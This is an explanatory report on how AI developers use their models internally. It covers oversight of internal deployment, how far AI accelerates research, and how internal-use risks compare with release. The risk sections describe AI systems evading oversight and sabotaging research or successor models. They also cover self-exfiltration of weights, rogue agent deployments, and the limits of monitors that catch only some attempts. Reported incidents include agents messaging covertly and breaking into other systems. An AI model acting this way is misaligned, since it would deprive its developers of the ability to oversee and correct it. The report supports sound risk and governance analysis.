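Supporters of independence care most about the power to refuse. Someone whose manager is responsible for building a model may find it hard to insist on delaying its release, particularly when a competitor has just released one. The Not For Private Gain review calls for the Foundation to have its own staff and to use its authority over the corporation. It objects to Taylor's description because it leaves out the Foundation's duty to oversee safety. Delaware's terms reflect the same worry about commercial pressure. On safety and security, the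 corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation also accepts part of the argument. When it appointed Christiano, it said that governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

The Hugging Face attack supports arguments for both technical expertise close to the work and independent oversight. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. A distant committee would hardly have done better, which favours more expertise close to the work. In late June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. People knew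 by then that something was wrong, and an independent person with the authority to halt the tests might have made a difference.

Finding and fixing a model's faults requires safety staff inside research, but refusing to go ahead requires someone whose position does not depend on research. A company can have both, and probably should. OpenAI has a reasonable version of this for releases, with safety staff inside research and a board committee that has delayed models. Independent oversight of internal use is weak, because management can remove the Safety Advisory Group's members at will and the board committee's powers are uncertain.

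It is hard to say whether OpenAI is unusual, because it is unclear who approves internal use at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Anthropic staff who carried out the 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview recommended going ahead with internal use, which suggests that someone else made the decision.

### More useful facts than a team's name

OpenAI has agreed to publish an annual report on its mission, with the first due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked it to explain there how the Safety and Security Committee uses its authority, what resources it has and how it learns of incidents. For internal use in particular, a few facts would tell outsiders far more than the words "AGI Deployment":

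- **Whom the CEO has designated to make decisions, if anyone.** If it were the head of products, the renamed organisation would have had much more control over internal use than it seems.
- **Who can give an agent new permissions.** It matters whether this person also runs the project that would benefit from them.
- **How often leadership has overruled the Safety Advisory Group.** Kolter's testimony about two delayed models is informative because it describes actual refusals. An equivalent figure for internal use would be even more valuable, as outsiders can't see those decisions at all.
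- **Who can restart a model after a stop.** The teams that pause an agent at night may have little power if a manager can switch it back on in the morning.
- **When the board committee hears about internal problems.** A committee that learns of an incident from the news cannot have helped to prevent it.

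## How do developers use their own models, and does this speed up AI development?

AI models write most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's research agents run for about three times as many hours as its researchers work. Many individual tasks now take a fraction of the time they used to, but AI development as a whole has probably sped up by much less, and even evaluators with inside access are unsure by how much. Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves.

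### What models do inside a developer

Coding is the best-documented use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes two jumps in how much code the company's engineers produce. The first came in 2025, when Claude began to run code itself instead of suggesting snippets for engineers to copy and paste. The second came in 2026, when models could work for longer without help. Engineers now mostly tell Claude what to build, then check the result. One employee said they had not written any code themselves for about five months.

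Claude also helps maintain Anthropic's infrastructure. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of API error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. That estimate overstates the time saved, because Anthropic would probably never have had an engineer spend four years on it. The company cites the fixes as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened.

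In another case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

Training runs need monitoring because a fault can waste a lot of computing time. OpenAI's research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex, according to a company statement that Charnock and colleagues quote. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (the running of finished models). A single average for "AI research tasks" would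 hide this large difference.

Models also run experiments. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code as fast as possible without breaking it. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean real training runs would become 52 times as fast.

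Developers also use models to make training material for other models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) mentions pretraining text, examples for alignment training, and the simulated environments in which models learn by trial and error. It discusses these uses because a model that tampered with the material could affect its successors.

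Developers also use models to evaluate other models. Anthropic has one copy of Claude judge whether another succeeded in a coding session without needing correction. By this measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The judge may miss the same mistakes as the model it is grading, so the increase is more informative than the 76% figure itself.

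METR, an outside organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, had access in early 2026 to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents did significant engineering work. When progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or looking for security flaws, they could complete projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement.

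### How much code models write and who checks it

The companies publish different things about AI-written code and human involvement, which makes them hard to compare.

| Company | Work by models | Involvement of people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 80% of the code it merged, as of May 2026 | Engineers direct and review, after an automated check by Claude |
| Google DeepMind | Most production code, as of October 2026 | People steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes |
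| OpenAI | 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in research, as of September 2026 | People set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems |

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the lines of code that staff merged into the company's main codebase before Claude Code launched in February 2025. That count includes only lines Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures Claude's share of engineering work, because an engineer might spend a morning working out what a program should do and then have Claude write all of it in ten minutes.

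The amount of code is also a poor measure of productivity, because a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The Google figures come from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). "Steered or contributed" is a looser standard than "reviewed", because someone who writes a one-line instruction has arguably steered a change even if they never read the resulting code. So the 88% is better evidence that Google's agents rarely choose their own work than that people check that work carefully.

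At Anthropic, Claude checks each proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. The check is useful because the engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs, but it would have missed the other two-thirds. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. It can hire more reviewers, produce less code or rely more on Claude's checks, and competition makes the last option tempting.

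### How long models stay inside

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, from 24 February to 7 April 2026. Even in this well-documented case, the length of the staff's head start depends on the end point used. It is shorter if counted until outside pilot users got access, and fifteen weeks if counted until the public could use a model of that class, Fable 5.

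Delaney and colleagues explain in a footnote that METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before release, and that OpenAI may have been testing the model for longer. Three weeks is therefore a minimum, and the common comparison with GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI is misleading because it may exaggerate how much internal periods have shortened. Delaney and colleagues still think that recent periods are probably shorter than GPT-4's, but they add that the exact length is often unknown.

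The cases from later in 2026 are no clearer:

- **GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI's staff were using it by August, and the first outside organisations got it in September.
- **Gemini 4 Argon.** On 30 September Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced that the model was "rolling out soon", without saying how long Google's staff had been using it. On the same day Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a review by an independent testing company, described it as available only to selected users.
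- **The unreleased model that OpenAI deactivated after the Hugging Face attack.** For this model there is no gap between internal use and release to measure.

How much better the internal model is may also matter more than how many weeks staff have had it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google launched four Gemini 4 models within about seven weeks. A company that releases models this often might keep each one internal only briefly, but it could always have a newer one that outsiders can't use. A six-week lead could matter more than a six-month lead if the model improved much more in that time.

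### Why hold a model back, and why release it early?

A developer might hold back a model to keep a competitive lead. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could use them for the same purpose. Competitors might also train their own models on a released model's answers. Anthropic cited a similar concern when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company removed a majority of the most informative evidence from the published version, saying it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

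The risk of misuse is another reason, and the main one Anthropic gave for restricting Mythos Preview. Anthropic shared the model with partners and released a successor to the public within months, which would be odd if its stated concern about misuse were a cover for keeping a secret lead.

Computing power is also scarce, and chips used to serve customers are unavailable for research. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Argon generated about 62,000 tokens (fragments of words) per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, so serving Argon to everyone could take a lot of computing power. Google has not said whether this is why it started with selected users.

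Companies that rent out computing power face the same choice on a larger scale. SemiAnalysis' *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking*, an opinion piece from August 2026, describes years of rivalry over chips between Google's Gemini team and its cloud business, and concludes that the cloud business had won. It also gave Google no chance of having the best model again, but Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in October, so the piece's account of Google's internal politics deserves some caution too.

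Companies also have strong reasons to release early. An unreleased model earns nothing directly, while the chips and staff behind it are very expensive. Customers find faults that employees miss, because they are more numerous and use the model in more unusual ways. A model that leads the market today may also be mediocre in three months. Argon was Google's first large proprietary model in more than seven months, and Google launched it at half price, which made it 40% cheaper per task than Astra. Google seems to have been trying to win customers back.

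The balance depends partly on how much a model speeds up research. If it makes research only slightly faster, keeping it secret sacrifices a lot of revenue for a small advantage. If it makes research several times faster, a developer might prefer to use its chips for research and let customers wait. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a shift of computing power and staff towards internal use could show how fast AI research is being automated.

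### Why faster tasks don't make research equally faster

Suppose staff on a ten-week research project spend five weeks writing code and analysing results, and five weeks waiting for experiments to finish on the company's chips. If a new model makes all the staff's work four times as fast, their five weeks of work shrink to one and a quarter, but they still wait five weeks for the experiments. The project now takes six and a quarter weeks, so it is only 1.6 times as fast.

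In general, if models speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole project speeds up by:

**1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

The term 1 − *p* is the time that the rest of the work takes, and *p/s* is the time that the accelerated part still takes. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law and first used it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Anthropic applies it to its own organisation.

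The table gives the overall speed-up for several values. The values of *p* are illustrative, not measurements of any company.

| Share of work that models speed up (*p*) | That part is 4 times as fast | That part is 10 times as fast | That part is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20 |

If models do 50% of the work, the project would be only twice as fast even if they finished their share instantly, because the rest would take as long as before. Extending models to more of the work would help much more than making them faster at what they already do.

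Researchers can easily misestimate *p*, which is the share of their time that AI-assisted tasks took before models helped, not the share they take now. If *p* is 80% and models make those tasks four times faster, the other 20% of the work will take up half of the new, shorter total. Researchers who looked only at how they spend their time now would conclude that AI helps with half of their work, when it helps with tasks that used to take 80% of their time.

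The formula also assumes that people do the same work as before, in sequence. Anthropic says its staff now take on more work as well as working faster. A team that can try ten ideas at once instead of two may have a better chance of finding a good one, even if each idea takes as long to test as before. In that case, the formula understates the benefit.

But more activity helps only if someone can use it. Anthropic's employees now produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. Scientists in other fields have the same problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

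Computing power also limits progress, and can do so more than the ten-week example suggests, because the example assumes that the wait for experiments stays the same. If agents let researchers propose three times as many experiments and the company has no more chips, the wait gets longer. The agents need chips too. Some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to Udinmwen. A company can buy more chips, but then the chips account for some of the faster progress.

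Agents can ease this limit by reducing the compute that experiments need, which is why Anthropic's test of faster training code matters despite its artificial set-up. If models found large savings of this kind in real training runs, they would shorten the wait for results as well as speed up the staff's work, which would raise *p* in the formula.

### What the companies have measured

*When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who see the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see the same use as a mundane extension of earlier software tools. The companies' measurements don't settle this disagreement, largely because most of them don't measure the speed of progress.

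In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

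The fourfold gain is relative to working with no AI at all, not to working with the model before Mythos Preview. It is a gain in individuals' output, not in how fast Anthropic's models improve. Applying it to the staff's half of the ten-week project gives the 1.6-fold speedup above.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regularly measuring how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by the first measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

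The 26% of work that Claude leads is the wrong value for *p* in the formula. Claude also speeds up work that people lead, so the share it accelerates is presumably much larger. The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes when Claude leads it. It is more useful for following a trend. If Claude led 60% a year later, people would be making far fewer of the decisions.

OpenAI has mostly published measures of activity. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably won't speed up as much.

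The same caution applies to OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human research day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures running time, not discoveries or successful experiments. If an agent spends eight hours on an approach that fails, those hours still count as a full workday.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, adds measures of agent costs and how researchers spend their time, as well as an index of its models' capabilities. The index comes closest to measuring progress, although it would also rise if OpenAI simply used more computing power. November figures also give a more modest picture of the "intern", with OpenAI's agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to Udinmwen. This is consistent with the September claim, since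 an intern can do more with supervision than alone, but it shows how much supervision still matters.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) addresses the most relevant question, whether development as a whole has become faster. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. According to Decrypt, Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

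Google's finding is compatible with Anthropic's poll. Staff could produce four times as much while models improved at the same rate as before, if chips or human decisions were limiting progress. Progress may also be getting harder, and it might have slowed without AI, in which case the steady trend would hide a real benefit. Google's index can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Some outside figures suggest that progress is accelerating. Anthropic notes that the length of task AI models can reliably complete used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. This measures what models can do rather than how busy their developers are. But developers have also been spending more on chips and trying new training methods, so the faster doubling is weak evidence that AI-assisted research is speeding up progress.

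Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a month after the company's report. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes the remarks to the Financial Times and says Kavukcuoglu also linked recursive self-improvement to faster releases.

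The disagreement is partly about words. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and builds its successor without people, and says it doesn't have one. The News International's description of Google's approach is much broader and includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model. Every leading developer uses AI this way. In this broader sense, AI could be a major factor in Google's progress without having made that progress much faster.

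Things may also have changed between October and late November, when Google released several more models. The incentives differ too, because the October finding is part of a safety report, where less acceleration means less risk to explain, while Kavukcuoglu was telling a newspaper why Google was catching up with its competitors. The October finding deserves more weight because Google compared capabilities over time, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave his own judgement of the causes.

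METR's assessment of Anthropic should have been the best evidence, since its evaluators had extensive access and did not work for the company. But METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Precise claims about acceleration from anyone with less access are therefore hard to believe.

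### Can models take over the rest?

Research will speed up much more only if models can do the work that people still do, especially choosing what to work on and recognising a dead end. Anthropic tested this on 129 real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better 64% of the time, up from 51% for Anthropic's best model five months earlier.

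Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when its researchers did badly, so this result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. Claude would be a useful second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but it would be a poor replacement for a researcher whose work is going well.

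Anthropic has also let Claude agents run a whole project on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The company measured how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision the results closed. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

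*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a much less impressive result. The research group Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. In the original technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the original's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

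Epoch's standard was harsh because researchers tend to publish the ideas that worked, which meant comparing the agents' work with a success rather than with typical research. The results are also early and cover only one technique. Still, an automated researcher would need to produce successes of this kind, and Anthropic's agents had the advantage of working on a problem that people had already found a way to score.

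Anthropic replies that great ideas are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a strong argument, and if it is right, agents could speed up development considerably without inventing a new technique. But scaling up uses more chips than any other part of the work, so the companies would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

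## How do the risks of internal use differ from those of release?

Release lets many people use a model, and some of them will want to do harm with it. Internal use involves fewer people, but the model can reach the code, data and computers that produce the developer's next models, and outsiders see little of what it does there. Nobody has measured enough to say which is more dangerous in general.

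### One model in two settings

A developer may sell access to a coding model and also run the same weights as an agent in its own research systems. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared these two kinds of use on six dimensions: configuration, access, applications, visibility to regulators, system boundaries and accountability. In their comparison, internal use is less constrained on all six. Evidence from later in 2026 supports some of these contrasts better than others. The table regroups their dimensions and adds how easily the company can stop the model.

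| | Public service | Agent inside the developer | Does the contrast hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters and usage limits | Often fewer filters, sometimes closer monitoring | Partly |
| Permissions | Whatever customers allow on their own systems | Research code, training runs, other models | Yes, for training systems |
| Users | Mostly strangers | Staff, contractors and other agents | Partly |
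| Data within reach | Each customer's own | Research secrets and possibly data on all users | Yes |
| Outside visibility | Anyone can test the model | Mostly what the company discloses | Yes, with some exceptions |
| Ease of stopping | The company can withdraw the service | The company can halt the agent | Little difference |

Companies sometimes remove filters for internal work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' chats ran for eleven months, until April 2026, without the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. Stix and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that companies would feel pressure to weaken internal safeguards because safeguards often make a model less capable, though they acknowledged that they were speculating.

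But those filters protect against harmful users. A developer may be better protected than its customers against a misbehaving agent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates catastrophic harm from most kinds of misbehaviour in internal use as "likely to be mitigated", and harm from outside use as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. So it is misleading to say simply that internal models have fewer safeguards.

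The contrast in permissions between internal and public systems is partly out of date. Kwon and Casper describe public systems as serving customers "at arm's length", which fits a chatbot better than an agent that a customer allows to act freely on its own servers. Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) could contribute to a catastrophe, and two of them happen in other organisations: undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in governments. Customers cannot, however, give an agent access to the developer's own training runs. The best argument for treating internal deployment as a separate problem is that it is "upstream" of external deployment, as Kwon and Casper put it, so a fault that an agent introduces into a training run can end up in every later product.

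Many business customers are not anonymous, and the people who account for 133 million chats are not a small group. Other AI systems can also be users, as Stix and colleagues point out. What users can change matters more than who they are. An employee may be able to rewrite a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, or connect the model to new tools.

Access to data differs mostly in breadth. A hospital's agent may read very sensitive records, but only that hospital's. An internal agent could in principle read data from all the developer's customers, as well as the developer's research secrets. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose, among other things, whether they forbid unsupervised access to customer data.

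Kwon and Casper go slightly too far when they write that internal use produces no external signals. Employees talk to journalists, and outsiders can see when an agent breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July. Outside reviewers also sometimes get access, though on the developer's terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Kwon and Casper also write that internal use removes public accountability entirely, but boards and employees can still object to what they know about.

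The last difference is how clearly a system is bounded, which affects how easily a company can stop it. An internal agent can call other models, change the code they depend on and start training runs. Kwon and Casper conclude that a check at any single point will miss the combined effect. For the same reason, switching off the agent may leave behind things it started.

### Sabotage of research or of successor models

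A model could sabotage safety research by hiding a flaw that researchers had asked it to find, or it could tamper with the data or code used to train its successor. Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about such risks into means, motive and opportunity. For deliberate sabotage to succeed, all of the following must be true:

- The model is misaligned, and sabotage would serve its goals.
- It can plan and carry out the sabotage without revealing this in its written reasoning or its actions.
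- Its work affects something important, such as the next model's training data.
- Monitors and reviewers miss the sabotage for long enough.
- The damage survives the successor's later training and testing.

Stix and colleagues imagine how a harmless instruction could produce the motive. A company tells an AI system to improve its AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it harder work, more computing power and more freedom. Then ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down. Each time it quietly gets around one, it achieves more, and its training reinforces the behaviour. Eventually it evades oversight habitually, although nobody gave it a harmful goal. In this hypothetical, the company keeps rewarding results without looking at how the system gets them. A company that checked some of the work might notice the evasions while they were still clumsy.

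Anthropic expects to catch sabotage because a model would have to attempt it repeatedly. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the August report, argues that a model trying to cause serious harm would probably make many attempts, many of them where monitors are running. The monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then limit the damage. If monitors catch only 5% of attempts, a model that makes 100 attempts has about a 0.6% chance of never being caught.

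However, that calculation assumes that each attempt has a separate chance of being caught. If the monitors cannot detect a particular kind of sabotage, they will miss every attempt at it. The blogger Zvi adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that dangerous misbehaviour may look much like the lesser misbehaviour that staff already see and tolerate, so detecting one attempt might change nothing.

A model can also do this kind of damage without intending to. Zvi notes that the agents in OpenAI's July incident incidentally corrupted part of the company's training pipeline. Anthropic's analysis leaves out honest mistakes, which may be reasonable for a study of misalignment, but a company that wants trustworthy successor models has to worry about mistakes as well as misalignment.

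### Copying of weights

An outside hacker, an employee or the model itself can copy a model's weights out of a company. Acharya and Delaney call the last case "self-exfiltration". Any of the three would have to gain access to the weights, get a very large amount of data past the company's security, and find enough computing power to run the model. A model that copied itself would also have to keep running without anyone shutting down the computers it was on.

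Delaney and colleagues think stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a released one, and possibly harder. One likely reason is that a company serving millions of customers has to keep the weights on more machines. But an unreleased model is a more tempting target, because a thief can't get the same abilities by paying for a subscription. Acharya and Delaney argue that the industry's security is probably too weak to stop attackers such as nation-states.

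A model's weights can be stolen before the model is deployed, whether internally or publicly. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping it, and the misuse of a public service by withdrawing it. Neither step protects the weights, which can be stolen for as long as they exist. METR adds that keeping a model secret gives it some protection.

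Anthropic argues that if one of its models copied itself to outside computers, the company would probably contain the harm. Zvi rejects this argument, and it seems weak. Anthropic would have no control over the copy, and whoever had it could train away its safeguards.

### Misuse by insiders

A malicious employee already has access to the model, so they don't have to steal it. They still need a version that will comply with their requests, abilities that public models don't offer, and a way to avoid suspicion from colleagues and anyone who reads the logs.

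A helpful-only model meets the first of these needs, and control of the system prompt might too. Stix and colleagues suggest that an employee free to write the prompt could tell the model to always act in that employee's interest. They cite the example of xAI's public chatbot Grok 3, whose prompt at one point reportedly told it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer seems to have confirmed this.

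An employee could also tamper with training so that later models were secretly loyal to them. This sabotage could continue after the employee had left the company.

The further an internal model is ahead of public ones, the more an insider gains by misusing it. If a public model would help almost as much with an attack, an employee has little reason to risk using the company's own. Delaney and colleagues therefore want developers to assess how much more internal models would help an attacker than public models already do. They recommend sending the details to regulators confidentially, because a description of a company's defences could also guide a malicious employee.

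Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats show that one of the conditions can hold on a large scale. The number of chats measures the opportunity for misuse but is not evidence that any occurred.

### Power in the hands of a few

In the most far-reaching scenario that Stix and colleagues describe, a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new model that is far ahead of anything outside the company. They use it to write persuasive messages, exploit people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes. They may intend to gain power from the start or drift into it, and the scenario might involve no theft and, at first, no obvious wrongdoing. Coups have traditionally needed many human conspirators, any of whom could refuse or expose the plot, but a small group with capable enough AI might not need them.

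This requires the company to have a lead large enough to matter outside the company, and outsiders must either not know about the lead or be unable to catch up in time. A small group must also control the model, the model must be able to replace most of the people whose help the group would otherwise need, and boards, employees and governments must fail to stop the group.

Stix and colleagues calculate how such a lead could grow, starting from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If a company used its models to raise this to nine times a year, it would achieve a normal year's threefold gain every six months, since two successive threefold gains make a ninefold gain. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it actually doubles it. A competitor still moving at the old pace would fall behind by another year's worth of normal progress every year.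 The gains would come from better software, so there might be no new data centre for outsiders to notice.

Known leads are much smaller. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its best Mythos model. Zvi estimated that Model 2 was about a month of progress ahead on Anthropic's general capability index. But on a test of diagnosing problems from the company's own research, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A developer could therefore have a small lead overall and a larger one in research, the ability most likely to extend its lead.

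Anthropic's August report, in a passage that Zvi quotes, warns that rapid progress could change power structures "both within and between nations". Its example is an authoritarian regime with a lead that keeps reinforcing itself. The same reasoning applies to a company's own leaders, even if they have better intentions. For now, competition is probably the best protection, because several developers have models of similar ability. It would weaken if one of them turned a small research lead into much faster progress.

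### Can a small number of internal uses be as risky as release?

In a simple formula, expected harm equals the number of uses times the chance that each use fails times the damage each failure does. The figures below are invented, and the units of damage are arbitrary.

| Over one year | Public service | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 million | 1 million |
| Chance that a session fails | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
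| Expected number of failures | 1 | 0.01 |
| Damage per failure | 1 | 100 |
| Expected harm | 1 | 1 |

The totals are equal because internal failures are 100 times rarer and 100 times worse, but changing any of the figures would change the result. If each internal session were ten times as likely to fail, the expected harm from internal use would be 10. If instead an internal failure did only ten units of damage, the expected harm would be 0.1.

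Equal totals can also produce very different failure records. If failures are independent, the public service has about a 63% chance of at least one failure in a year, so its developer would soon have a failure to learn from. Internal use has a 99% chance of no failures in a year and about a 90% chance of none in ten years. A developer with no internal failures would therefore know very little about whether its risk was acceptable.

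Failures are unlikely to be independent, because every copy of a model has the same weights. A flaw that affects one session can affect thousands of similar ones. This is true of both internal use and release, but internal agents may also be working on the same code, where their errors could add up.

#### What nobody has measured

Developers could count their internal sessions, but they don't publish figures that outsiders could compare with public use. The number of sessions may be large. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases of models breaking into real computer systems. These included evaluations, training environments and logs from agents working under other agents, so the total is not a count of staff use.

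The chance of failure is harder to estimate, even with that many transcripts. The search found four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts. This is close to the invented figure above only by coincidence. Most of the transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access found three of the four incidents. That rate, about one in 47,000, is more than 2,500 times as high. Neither figure is the failure rate of ordinary internal use, and both cover only one kind of failure.

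Damage is the least certain figure. The loss from a fraud against a customer can be measured in money, but nobody knows how to estimate the damage from a safety test that a model has secretly sabotaged, because it depends on what the company later does with a model it wrongly believes to be safe.

Anthropic uses a similar formula for the risk of misalignment, multiplying the probability of misalignment by the harm that would follow and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Including safeguards makes sense because they differ between internal use and release. Zvi replies that the formula is true by definition but that nobody knows how to calculate its terms. Anthropic describes them in words such as "low" and "very low". This at least shows which assumptions matter, but nobody can use these words to work out whether a hundredfold difference in damage outweighs a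 hundredfold difference in use.

Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models less likely in external use than in internal use, because it expects external use to be lower in volume and more cautious. This is surprising because people usually assume that the public uses a model far more than its developer does. Anthropic's view may be partly because the analysis concentrates on Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted partners, and Model 2, which was not available outside the company at all. The comparison doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people, the area where release looks worst.

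### Hostile users and the off switch

Release exposes a model to far more people who want to misuse it. If one person in 10,000 wanted help with a serious crime, a service with 100 million users would have 10,000 such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would probably have one or none. Once one hostile user finds a way around a model's refusals, others can also copy it. METR argues that testing before release is not enough, but agrees that such testing can prevent many harms, including cybercrime and the wide spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

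Publishing a model's weights is harder to reverse than selling access to the model or putting it to any ordinary internal use. A company that sells access can block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. It can do none of these things once people have downloaded the weights, and anyone who has them can train away the model's refusals on their own computers.

There is a good case that internal use is safer than release. The company knows who its employees are, can discipline them and can turn the model off, which it sometimes does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company stopped higher-risk training environments for its unreleased models for several weeks in 2026 while it built new monitoring. Most of this training then resumed, but some remained paused.

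However, an off switch works only if someone uses it in time and the harm stops when the model does. There are several situations in which this fails:

- **Nobody notices.** A company has no reason to stop an agent whose sabotage looks like ordinary work.
- **The damage outlasts the session.** Turning off a model doesn't remove its faulty code from a training run or recover stolen weights.
- **Some copies are out of reach.** A rogue deployment is a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* judged that internal agents could plausibly have started small ones at the time, though not robust ones.
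- **The company depends on the model.** If a model does much of the engineering, stopping it also stops a lot of other work. Managers may wait for stronger evidence than they would want for a product.
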